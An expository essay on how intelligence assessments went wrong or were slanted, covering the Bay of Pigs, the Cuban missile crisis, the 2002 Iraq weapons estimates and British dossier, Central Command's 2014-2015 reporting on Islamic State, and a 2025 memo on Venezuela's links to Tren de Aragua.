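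Taylor's Cuba Study Group gave a more immediate explanation. Its *Immediate Causes of Failure of the Operation Zapata* (1961) attributes the defeat to a shortage of ammunition, caused partly by inexperienced troops firing too much. This is compatible with Kirkpatrick's account, since the air attacks also stopped ships from bringing more ammunition. But the group was not very independent. Two of its members, Dulles and Admiral Arleigh Burke of the Joint Chiefs, belonged to organisations that had planned or assessed the operation.

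Kirkpatrick's survey angered the few senior officials allowed to read it, according to a CIA history. Many CIA officials and Cuban exiles blamed Kennedy's refusal of air support, the Deseret News noted when the survey became public in 1998. *Analysis by CIA Deputy Director for Plans Bissell, January 18* is Bissell's long reply to the survey, and it includes a section on "Agency vs. Government Responsibility". On the air strikes, Kirkpatrick argued that even after a successful landing, 1,500 men might well have lost to Castro's army of 32,000 and militia of 200,000. But he deliberately passed no judgement on anyone outside the CIA, so his survey doesn't show how much of the blame was Kennedy's.

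### The objections Kennedy heard

Kennedy received repeated advice against the plan. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, sent him memos opposing it in February and April. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, gave him another at the end of March and spoke against the landing in front of Kennedy's senior advisers on 4 April. Friedman reports that McNamara told Taylor's inquiry he had known the Chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work, but had still considered it the best opportunity the United States would get. If McNamara could understand the odds and back the landing anyway, a clearer memo might not have stopped Kennedy.

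Schlesinger and Fulbright opposed the invasion mainly because of the damage it would do to America's reputation and principles. Neither had a staff that could check the planners' claims about the Cuban resistance. Kennedy heard good reasons not to invade, but he needed somebody to tell him that there was almost no evidence for the expected uprising.

The psychologist Irving Janis offered a different explanation in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He defined groupthink as what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. Schlesinger's memoir fits this well, since he reproached himself for sitting silent in the Cabinet Room after objecting in private. Later scholars were less convinced. In 1998 Roderick Kramer, an organisational researcher at Stanford, used declassified records to argue that Kennedy's political calculations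 explained the decision better, including how it would look to abandon a plan begun under Eisenhower. Laboratory tests of Janis's theory have had mixed results.

The planners' papers are another reason to doubt that groupthink was the main problem. In them, "fair" had become "good" and potential sympathisers were described as insurgents before Kennedy's advisers discussed either point. A group more willing to disagree would have started with the same errors, though someone might have asked Gray what percentage chance he meant by "fair".

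### October 1962

Dulles and Bissell lost their jobs. Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs in June 1961 that he wanted their advice to be "direct and unfiltered" and to cover more than narrowly military questions. He brought Taylor into the White House as his military adviser and set up the Situation Room so his staff could read cables for themselves. He also began receiving a daily intelligence digest, the forerunner of the President's Daily Brief.

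On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that aerial photographs showed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He and most of the advisers he gathered leaned at first towards bombing them, but he let them argue for most of a week before deciding. He stayed away from some meetings, and his brother Robert later wrote that this made people speak more freely. Supporters of an air strike and of a naval blockade wrote separate papers and then criticised each other's, a process similar to what scholars later called multiple advocacy. On 21 October Kennedy questioned the military about the air strike in person. Taylor told him that the best they could offer was to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. Kennedy could see from this that some missiles might survive and be fired, and he confirmed the blockade.

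The new habits probably led to that week of argument, which probably turned Kennedy away from an immediate strike. It is hard to credit them with much more. This time Kennedy had photographs, and no restless brigade was waiting in Guatemala. He settled the final terms with a handful of aides, secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey without telling the rest of the group. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then chose to withdraw his missiles. Luck also played a part, since none of Kennedy's advisers knew that Soviet troops in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons.

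Independent analysts also made mistakes. Kirkpatrick had recommended that the Board of National Estimates, which Kent chaired, judge the chances of any future covert operation on this scale. In September 1962 the board, which had no invasion plan to promote, wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

The new arrangements had not changed the policy towards Castro either. In *Recommendations of the Cuban Study Group*, Taylor and his colleagues reported a general feeling that there could be "no long-term living with Castro as a neighbor". The administration then expanded its covert operations against him. The National Security Archive (2019) argues that these operations make Soviet and Cuban worries about defending the island look much more credible in hindsight. Kennedy had better advice during the missile crisis than in 1961, but his campaign against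 Castro had probably helped to cause the crisis.

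## The Iraq weapons assessments, 2002 to 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told President George W. Bush and Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Congress authorised the use of force less than two weeks later, and in March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, found no significant stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991.

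The Iraq assessment included objections from critics consulted during its drafting, whereas the CIA's Bay of Pigs planners had kept most potential critics away from their plan. The objections turned out to be right about the main nuclear evidence. But the public version barely conveyed them, and the president's daily briefings seem to have played them down.

### What the tubes were for

In March 2001, intelligence reports indicated that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The Energy Department, the government's main source of expertise on nuclear technology, thought the tubes were casings for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

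Bush later appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to find out why the agencies had been wrong about Iraq. Its Iraq chapter, *Case Study*, treats the tubes as a largely technical question that the agencies could have answered at the time. The tubes were made of the same alloy and had exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The army's conventional weapons experts called rockets a "highly unlikely" use for the tubes without knowing that rocket's dimensions. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

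The agencies also took the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of how badly Iraq wanted the tubes, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes with looser tolerances. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story, which left almost nothing Iraq could say or do that would count against the theory that they were for centrifuges.

The agencies agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge. That was true but not very informative, since the Energy Department calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to make one bomb a year. The rocket explanation also left some questions open, because Iraq kept looking abroad for better tubes even though, the Survey Group found, it had accepted lower-quality local ones for the same rockets just before the war. The Group attributed the continued search largely to inefficiency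 and frightened engineers.

### The Estimate and its dissents

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint paper, and one on a subject like this normally takes several months. Senator Richard Durbin asked for the Iraq Estimate on 9 September 2002 and wanted it within three weeks. The agencies settled the text in one long meeting. A committee of nuclear experts had tried several times to arrange a discussion of the tubes before then, but it never took place.

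The National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) ran to about 90 pages and opened with a summary of key judgments. It stated with moderate confidence that Iraq was "reconstituting" its nuclear programme, meaning that Iraq was restoring its ability to enrich uranium. Two agencies disagreed with parts of this, and the key judgments included a dissent note from each.

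The Energy Department's dissent was a single sentence in brackets after the passage on the aluminium tubes. The department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme but thought the tubes were probably not part of it.

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) rejected both points. Its view took up two long paragraphs near the end of the key judgments, and the opening paragraph referred readers to it. INR thought Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep and acquire the means. But it said the activities the agencies had detected did not "add up to a compelling case" that he was pursuing a full programme, and it declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. It accepted the Energy Department's engineering analysis of the tubes and added two reasons of its own, that Iraq was ordering a very large number and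 was making unusually little effort to hide the purchases. In an annex on page 84, INR also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

The phrase "most agencies" in the main text obscured a serious disagreement about the evidence among the agencies that believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency told the commission that they would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department dismissed the tubes as evidence and relied on everything else, including a report that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger, which later turned out to rest on forged documents. A reader who trusted the Energy Department on centrifuges and the CIA on the rest of the evidence would have ended up close to INR's position, but the Estimate counted both agencies in the majority. A senior CIA official complained to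 the commission that in this process the FBI had the same vote as the Energy Department, whatever the subject.

The Energy Department's position may not have been purely technical. Its analyst told the commission that nobody had pressured the department, but also that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding.

The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the Estimate's five-page summary, according to congressional aides who looked after the classified copies. But the summary included both dissents on the tubes, so legislators who read only that far would still have seen the disagreement. They would have missed INR's remark about African uranium and much of the supporting detail.

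### The public white paper

Most people, and probably many legislators, knew the assessment through a shorter unclassified paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), released about a week before the votes. The White House had asked for this paper in May, four months before Durbin's request for the Estimate, although it looked like a summary of the Estimate. Prados's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* describes a draft from July. Work on the two documents ran in parallel until officials tried to make the texts match.

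The table compares what the two papers told readers about the nuclear programme.

| Subject | Classified Estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the programme | "in the view of most agencies, Baghdad is reconstituting its nuclear weapons program" | "most analysts assess Iraq is reconstituting its nuclear weapons program" |
| A bomb within the decade | "probably", with a pointer to INR's alternative view | "probably", with no pointer |
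| Purpose of the tubes | "compelling evidence" of a nuclear programme for most agencies; the Energy Department disagrees by name | "Most intelligence specialists" think centrifuges, "but some believe" conventional weapons |
| Whether Iraq has a bomb now | "we assess that Saddam does not yet have nuclear weapons" | "Saddam probably does not yet have nuclear weapons" |
| Gaps in the evidence | "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | Because Iraq hides things, specific information "is yet to be uncovered" |

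The small change from "most agencies" to "most analysts" could lead readers to picture the dissenters as a few stubborn individuals, when one of them was the department with the most expertise on centrifuges. The white paper also introduced the dispute with the statement that "all intelligence experts agree" that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons and that the tubes could be used in centrifuges. Readers therefore saw a claim of agreement before they learned that some experts thought the tubes were for something else.

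In the last row, a caveat about what the agencies didn't know becomes evidence of Iraq's guilt. The Estimate said that the agencies lacked information. The white paper left this out of its key judgments, and its main text attributed the gap to Iraqi concealment. Similarly, "we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts became "Baghdad hides large portions" of them.

The drafters also removed "we judge" and "we assess" from several sentences, so "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes became "Iraq has continued" them. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that when Senate staff asked why, officials said the change was "purely for stylistic reasons", because the paper would speak for the whole government and "we" no longer fitted. That may well be true. An editor could have written "intelligence agencies assess that" instead, but deleting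 the phrase was quicker and read better.

Other changes are harder to attribute to style. The Estimate listed ways that Iraq could deliver biological weapons, and the white paper added "including potentially against the US Homeland". When Senate staff asked them, neither George Tenet, the CIA's director, nor the official who had overseen the Estimate knew who had added those words. A *provenance record*, a log of the sources, drafts and edits behind a document, would have shown who did.

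Most of the changes made Iraq sound more dangerous or the agencies more certain, but some did not, which is roughly what one would expect from hurried editors with a shared belief. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, slightly overstated the pattern when he said that the changes "broke all in one direction". The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), which compared the papers line by line, lists several alarming claims that the white paper left out, such as a judgement that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. The Carnegie comparison also slightly overstates the pattern in places. It quotes the white paper as stating flatly that Iraq had resumed making chemical agents, but cuts the sentence off before "probably including mustard, sarin, cyclosarin, and VX".

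The white paper left out some of the agencies' judgements for a fair reason, secrecy. One was that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States unless he thought an American attack was coming. In a letter to Senator Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, Tenet explained that he didn't want to show Saddam how American agencies expected him to behave. But the public version therefore lacked the finding that most weakened the case for war, and readers had no way of knowing that it existed.

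### The daily briefs and the speeches

Bush had been reading about Iraq's weapons in his daily briefs long before the Estimate. The table compares the white paper's wording with the Estimate's, but outsiders cannot do the same for the briefs because the government has kept nearly all the relevant ones secret. In its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the commission, which saw a selection of the briefs, called them "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the Estimate.

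Part of the problem was the format. An article of about a page has little room to express doubt, and none in its headline. The commission found that some titles were more alarming than the text beneath them, and that some articles dismissed contrary evidence as a cover story. Repetition made this worse, because a president who reads about the same weapons programme week after week may think the evidence is growing, even if every article relies on one informant. This happened with Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories. Almost 100 intelligence reports on them came from an Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up.

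Readers' interest also led to more briefs. When a senior official asked a follow-up question, the answer often went out as another article in the same series, so other officials saw a growing number of articles on Iraq. Each article might have been a reasonable answer, but together they exaggerated how much the agencies knew.

The Estimate came with a one-page summary for Bush, which included INR's dissenting view that the evidence pointed to "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". But this was a single page, and Bush also received months of briefings.

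By then his administration had already taken a public position. In September 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney called the tubes "irrefutable evidence" of a nuclear programme (Barstow, Broad and Gerth, *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, 2004). Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, described them as "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs" (Warrick, 2003). No intelligence agency's position was that strong. The CIA had been telling senior officials that the agencies disagreed, although it presented its own view as much more likely. On 13 September *Iraq* (2002), a report by the Energy Department's Office of Intelligence, repeated that the tubes were probably for conventional weapons. Tenet later told the New York Times that the administration had received the alternative views after the agencies drafted the Estimate in late September, by which time Cheney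 and Rice had already made their statements.

### Forty-five minutes

Britain published its own dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002, with a foreword by the prime minister, Tony Blair. The dossier disclosed more of the doubt about the aluminium tubes than the American white paper did, stating that no definitive intelligence linked them to a nuclear programme. Its most famous claim was about chemical and biological weapons, and investigators later published enough of the drafts for readers to trace that claim from one paper to the next.

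The 45-minute claim began with a report that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, circulated at the end of August 2002. An established source had passed on a claim from the Iraqi military that chemical and biological munitions could be with units and ready to fire within 20 to 45 minutes. The report didn't specify which munitions, or where they would come from.

The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the British government's agreed assessments, used the report in a classified paper on 9 September. The committee kept only the upper end of the report's range and added its own interpretation that the munitions would come from storage sites close to the front. The paper said they "could be with military units and ready for firing within 45 minutes". It still attributed this claim to intelligence and kept the word "could".

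In a draft of the dossier a week later, the main text said that Iraqi forces "may be able to" deploy the weapons in 45 minutes, while the summary stated as fact that they could. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, pointed out the mismatch to John Scarlett, the intelligence committee's chairman. The drafters then changed the main text to "are able to" instead of softening the summary. Blair's foreword said that Iraq's military planning allowed for some of its weapons of mass destruction to be ready within 45 minutes of an order.

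The dossier made the 45-minute claim four times without saying what kind of weapon it meant, and this omission mattered more than the loss of "could" and "may". Intelligence officials believed the original report referred to short-range battlefield weapons, such as artillery or mortar shells. The claim was unremarkable for such weapons, since an army might well be able to move them from a nearby depot in under an hour. The Sun ran the headline "Brits 45 mins from doom" over a story about British troops and tourists in Cyprus. Even Blair, who had signed the dossier's foreword, told Parliament in February 2004 that when it voted for war he had not known the claim was about battlefield weapons.

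Brian Jones, who ran the Defence Intelligence Staff's section on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, objected that the dossier was too certain about chemical weapons production and the 45-minute claim. His superiors told him that another report settled the matter but was too secret for him to see. He put his reservations in writing on 19 September, five days before publication. Neither the assessment nor the dossier mentioned them, because the British committee worked by consensus and did not usually include dissents.

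MI6 withdrew the secret report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the source. A later report from the same source had described chemical agents in glass containers, and someone had pointed out at the time that this resembled a scene in the film *The Rock*. In 2004 MI6 also withdrew the intelligence behind the 45-minute claim.

### What the inquiries could examine

Five major reports followed in the two countries. Only the last may have examined everything from the raw intelligence to the decision to go to war.

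The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on more than 30,000 pages of documents and over 200 interviews. It found that the Estimate's main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying reports, as Kerr (2004) notes in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The committee had to ask specifically for intelligence that contradicted the agencies' conclusions. The agencies replied that they were working on it and had meanwhile found six more volumes of material supporting those conclusions. The White House refused to let the committee see the daily briefs, and the senators postponed the question of whether officials had exaggerated the intelligence in public. Rockefeller said he was disappointed by this, the Sun Journal reported.

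The Silberman-Robb commission saw some of the briefs, but it took no testimony under oath and had no authority to investigate how policymakers used what they read. It concluded that the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons and had failed to make clear how little evidence they had.

In 2008 the Senate committee returned to the politicians' role, comparing speeches by senior officials with the intelligence available at the time. It found no support in that intelligence for several claims about Iraq's weapons (Crail, *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*). Rockefeller, by then the chairman, said the administration had repeatedly presented as fact intelligence that was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent" (Aftergood, 2008, *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*). The committee found that speeches about the nuclear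 programme generally matched the agencies' conclusions but failed to convey how much the agencies disagreed. Comparing documents couldn't show what anyone had told the president in private.

In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004. It said the 45-minute claim should not have appeared without an explanation of what it referred to, and that the dossier had not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough. It found no deliberate distortion. The committee concentrated on systems and procedures. Its terms of reference did not cover the political decision to go to war, so the Liberal Democrats refused to take part.

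Sir John Chilcot's inquiry had the widest scope and took seven years. It reported in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified". Blair's foreword to the dossier had said the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot thought the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair that the intelligence did not establish this beyond doubt, but he found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. The inquiry could not compel witnesses, and it did not rule on whether the war was legal.

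### Error or politicization

The inquiries that looked for pressure on analysts mostly didn't find it. Everyone the Silberman-Robb commission interviewed denied changing a judgement for political reasons, and the CIA's ombudsman had reached the same conclusion. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, read the 2004 Senate report the same way. But analysts who had slanted their work to suit the White House might not admit it or might not have noticed, so their denials shouldn't settle the matter.

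Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures for the CIA, had better evidence that the mistakes came from analytic error. Foreign intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. The administration pressed the CIA hardest on whether Saddam was working with al-Qaeda. If pressure explained the mistakes, the worst ones should have been on that question, but the agency largely resisted.

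The timing of the tubes dispute also supports Jervis. The CIA concluded in 2001 that the tubes were for centrifuges, well before the administration began making its public case for war. The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and were afraid of doing so again. Political pressure also seems unlikely to have stopped the army's rocket experts from checking a rocket's dimensions.

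Paul Pillar, who oversaw intelligence analysis on the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He noted that the White House never asked for a strategic assessment of Iraq before going to war. Congress requested the Estimate. In his account, nobody needed to order analysts to change a sentence, because they all knew which conclusions would be welcome. The official in Pillar's post similarly told the commission that a "zeitgeist" permeated the analysts' work, but he also said he didn't see how they could have reached a different conclusion from the evidence they had.

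Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) explains why leaders might do this. A leader who has publicly committed to a controversial policy needs support, and intelligence carries more authority than a politician's opinion. The events of 2002 fit this explanation. The administration commissioned a public paper in May, and Cheney and Rice made their claims in September, before the Estimate. The agencies' conclusions also hardened after December 2000, when they had said that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that this shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence by policymakers.

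The evidence on conditions inside the CIA's weapons centre supports both sides. Analysts there said managers rewarded work that fitted the consensus, and two who pressed for corrections after the invasion had to leave. But in a 2004 survey, 17 per cent of the centre's analysts said that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 per cent across the CIA's analytic staff. This suggests that the conformity, though real, wasn't peculiar to Iraq.

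Analytic error better explains why the agencies believed that Iraq had these weapons, but politics does more to explain why they sounded so certain and why the public versions of their assessments were worded with even more certainty. Jervis came close to accepting this, since he thought the political atmosphere had discouraged critical analysis and encouraged excessive certainty.

### What the dissents achieved

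INR was right that the evidence did not show a revived nuclear programme, and INR and the Energy Department were both right about the tubes. Because the Estimate recorded their dissents by name, investigators could later establish who had been right and on what grounds, and subsequent reforms drew on those findings. The dissents also helped sceptics in Congress. Graham read the Estimate, pressed Tenet to declassify more of it and voted against the war.

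The dissents did not stop Congress from voting for war, by 296 to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Their wording and position may have mattered a little, since a hurried reader sees "most agencies" first and might not ask which agency knows about centrifuges. But better placement would probably not have been enough. INR's note in the key judgments covered only the nuclear programme, so a legislator who accepted it fully could still believe that Iraq had anthrax and nerve gas. Even on nuclear weapons, INR overestimated Iraq, since it thought Saddam was making at least a limited effort and the Survey Group found none.

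The State Department's dissenters worked for Colin Powell, the secretary of state. When he presented the American case to the United Nations on 5 February 2003, he acknowledged the dispute over the tubes, saying that most American experts thought they were for centrifuges, while "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves" argued that they were for rockets. This was accurate, but it grouped his own analysts with the Iraqi government and did not mention that they worked for him.

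International inspectors, who had returned to Iraq in November, investigated independently and agreed with INR and the Energy Department. They told the Security Council on 7 March that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that the documents about uranium from Niger were forgeries. The invasion began on 20 March.

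## Disputes over slanted US intelligence, 2014 to 2026

The search of Iraq after the invasion settled who had been right about its weapons. Later disputes over American intelligence have been harder to settle, because each side has accused the other of interfering with honest analysis. In 2015 analysts at US Central Command said their supervisors were making the war against Islamic State look more successful than it was, and the supervisors said they were correcting weak drafts. Since 2025 the Trump administration has removed intelligence officials and withdrawn papers, saying it wants to end political bias, while its critics think the removals are causing bias.

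### How supervisors edited the reports

Central Command runs American military operations in the Middle East. Gregory Ryckman became deputy head of its intelligence directorate in May 2014, and Major General Steven Grove became head on 9 June. The next day Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul. In August American aircraft began bombing the group to support the Iraqi army, which American troops were advising and training.

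Military intelligence staff normally report on the enemy and leave friendly forces to the operations staff. Analysts at Central Command also had to cover the Iraqi army. If they wrote that Iraqi soldiers were running away, they were also implying that their own command's campaign was going badly.

On 28 May 2015, eleven days after Islamic State took the city of Ramadi, an analyst complained to the inspector general of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied Central Command's analysts. He alleged that leaders of Central Command's intelligence directorate were imposing a "false narrative" of Iraqi success through many edits, large and small. A second analyst made a similar complaint. The Daily Beast reported that 50 analysts had formally complained, but according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM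 Intelligence Products* (2017), only these two had.

Investigators found edits of the kind the analysts described. One edit changed "flee" to "leave", and another changed "slow progress" to "deliberate progress". A draft reported that the Iraqi army had lost control of a city, but in the final version the army "ceded the severely damaged city center and repositioned troops in nearby neighborhoods".

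Witnesses who defended the editing said the leaders wanted unemotional language and terms from military doctrine, which the commander would understand. That explains some changes better than others. An editor who knows that a retreat was orderly has a good reason to call it a withdrawal. But "leave" is not a technical term, and it does not convey that anyone had panicked.

The choice of evidence probably mattered more than the wording. Grove and Ryckman gave great weight to reports from American officers in the field. Ryckman wrote on one slide that analysts should "NEVER" comment on certain Iraqi actions without confirmation from the forward headquarters, though he later changed this to "VERY SELDOM". Relying on these reports was not unreasonable, since the United States had lost much of its ability to collect intelligence in Iraq when its troops left in 2011. But the officers in the field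 were helping the Iraqi units whose performance they were describing. In the House Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017), Major General Mark Quantock, who later took over Grove's job, acknowledged that operational information has its own biases.

Some analysts also said that bad news needed more proof than good news, which the leaders denied. Such a standard would slant briefings even if no editor changed a word. Suppose analysts have ten reports of Iraqi gains and ten of Iraqi setbacks, all equally reliable, and a second source can confirm half of each. If editors demand confirmation only for the setbacks, the commander will read about ten gains and five setbacks.

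Ryckman also wanted each report to be consistent with earlier ones or to explain why the assessment had changed. One senior analyst thought this was a fair concern, because a commander who reads one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday will be confused. But the rule slows down every change in the assessment. When an army is collapsing, reports about it will stay too optimistic for a while, even if the editor doesn't care who is winning.

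The editing often happened at night or in the early morning, after the drafters had gone home, and they seldom learned the reasons for it. Some drafters stopped submitting assessments that they thought would conflict with their leaders' view. One division leader said a person could only "get lit up by a three-star" so many times before looking for another way to put things.

One incident seems to have done a lot of damage. In October 2014 Grove reprimanded a staff officer in front of a large audience because a version of a slide about the air campaign had reached the Pentagon before Grove or the commander, General Lloyd Austin, had seen it. The inspector general thought the criticism was about procedure, but some analysts took it as punishment for saying that Islamic State was doing well. Later that month one of them advised colleagues by email to "choose your battles wisely".

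### What the analysts' survey measured

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, asks analysts in an annual survey whether anyone has tried to distort or suppress their analysis "in the face of persuasive evidence". In 2015, 45 people at Central Command answered yes. Published accounts give these same 45 people as 38, 40 or 41 per cent. The inspector general's report uses both 38 per cent, which is based on all 119 respondents, and 41 per cent, which leaves out anyone who said the question didn't apply to their work.

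| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command: yes | 16% | 41% | 22% |
| All combatant commands: yes | 28% | 23% | 25% |
| All intelligence agencies: yes | 12% | 15% | 18% |
| Number of Central Command respondents | 23 | 125 | 45 |

The survey was voluntary, and people could answer it twice. The 125 respondents in 2015 made up about 11 per cent of the directorate. If nobody else there had complaints, the share of all staff with a complaint would be below 4 per cent. The survey ran from August to October that year, while newspapers were reporting the allegations, which may have made aggrieved analysts especially keen to respond.

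The same survey included a more informative question, about how well managers protected analysis from deliberate distortion. In 2015, 81 per cent of Central Command respondents were satisfied with their immediate supervisor in this respect, close to the figures for the years before and after. Satisfaction with middle and senior managers fell from 70 per cent in 2014 to 38 per cent in 2015, then recovered to 67 per cent. Exhaustion was widespread, but it would probably have lowered both ratings, so it probably doesn't explain why respondents blamed the managers above their immediate supervisors.

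The inspector general's interviews had similar results. Of 82 Central Command analysts, 40 believed that leaders were imposing a narrative, setting a higher burden of proof for some findings or demanding extra sources for them. The report says that 26 per cent, or 21 analysts, believed the burden of proof was higher, but investigators hadn't specifically asked 34 of the 82 about it. If all 21 were among the 48 who were asked, they would make up 44 per cent of that group.

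### Why two inquiries reached different conclusions

The first findings on Central Command's intelligence reports were published in August 2016 by three Republican congressmen, including Mike Pompeo, who became CIA director the following year. Their group, the House Joint Task Force (2016), concluded that the reports were consistently more optimistic than other agencies' and typically more optimistic than events warranted. Five months later, the Defense Department's inspector general found no "systematic or intentional distortion".

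| | House task force | Inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 10, plus a phone call with the first complainant | 120 |
| Documents | Part of what it asked for | 17 million files searched |
| What it compared the reports with | Other agencies' assessments and later events, across four military campaigns | The reports' own first drafts, for a random sample of 140 |
| Main finding | Too optimistic | No systematic or intentional distortion |

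Both findings can be true because the task force looked mainly at how the reports turned out, while the inspector general looked mainly for a deliberate or consistent effort to distort them. A general who trusted his officers in the field and cut bad news they didn't confirm could produce overly hopeful reports without intending to mislead anyone.

The inspector general's witnesses partly supported the task force. Some officials elsewhere in the government saw no great difference between Central Command's reports and their own, but others thought Central Command's were rosier. A senior intelligence officer deployed with the task force fighting Islamic State said its assessments were mostly accurate but probably at the "most aspirational side of the spectrum". None of these officials thought the slant was deliberate, and none had compared the reports systematically.

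The inspector general's review of 140 reports, the most careful test anyone ran, produced mixed results. Of the 45 edits that changed how strong Islamic State appeared, 30 made it look weaker and 15 made it look stronger. Seven edits made the Iraqi army look stronger and eight made it look weaker. But when reviewers judged the tone of whole reports, they found that editing had made Islamic State look stronger in nine cases and weaker in five, the opposite of what the analysts alleged.

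The inspector general said that the split between the 30 edits that made Islamic State look weaker and the 15 that made it look stronger was not statistically significant at the 90 per cent level. If each edit were an independent coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. But edits in the same report aren't independent, because they tend to come from the same editor on the same night. The inspector general's test compared averages across reports instead. The dates are also suggestive. The first complainant said that leaders had tightened their control in early October 2014, and from that month on the split was 29 to 13.

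The method would have missed several kinds of slant. Reviewers didn't count paragraphs that editors had added, because they couldn't tell whether these reflected new intelligence. They started from the analyst's first draft, so they couldn't see what an analyst had decided not to write. A first draft that was already too optimistic would have passed if nobody changed it. Reviewers could work out who had changed the tone in only nine of 32 reports, and why in only one, because Central Command kept drafts but didn't log the reasons for changes.

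The standard of proof is unclear in both inquiries. Glenn Fine, the acting inspector general, told the House committee that his office "didn't apply that burden of proof" to either side and followed the evidence. But he repeatedly concluded that the evidence did not "substantiate" an allegation, and a reader can't tell how much evidence would have been enough. The task force set no standard either, and its conclusions had a narrow base. It spoke to five analysts besides the complainant. Four more declined, possibly out of fear, and Defense Department officials sat in on the interviews.

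Central Command's reports probably leaned towards optimism, but nobody has shown that its leaders intended this. BuzzFeed News' *Pentagon Report* covered the inspector general's findings under a headline saying that the military "spun" its intelligence, which suggested intent. The House Intelligence Committee's Democrats, who published their own findings in 2016, criticised an insular process that stifled dissent but found no sign that the White House had asked for good news.

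Some of the public optimism came from outside the intelligence directorate. In March 2015 Austin told Congress that Islamic State was in a "defensive crouch", two months before it took Ramadi. The directorate's leaders told the task force that this had not been their best assessment.

Fine (2017), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine*, called the analysts' widespread belief in distortion a significant problem in itself and blamed the leaders for failing to deal with it. He made 29 recommendations, many of which matched the task force's. Central Command's next leaders held monthly meetings with staff and sent a junior analyst in with the commander's morning reading to answer his questions, so he could hear from a drafter without an editor in between.

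### The memo on Venezuela

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. Outside a declared war, the act applies only to an invasion or "predatory incursion" by a foreign nation or government. Trump's proclamation therefore stated that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela.

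In March 2025, President Trump said that Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua. A few days later, the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had concluded in February that it probably wasn't. Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, then asked the National Intelligence Council to rethink the matter. The council writes the agencies' joint assessments, including the 2002 Estimate on Iraq. In an email that the Times later described, Kent asked for "some rewriting" and more analysis so that the document would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or Trump.

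The council produced a new memo on 7 April and kept its conclusion. It judged that Maduro's government tolerated conditions in which the gang could operate, but probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. In a dissent note, FBI analysts agreed with most of the assessment but thought that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies.

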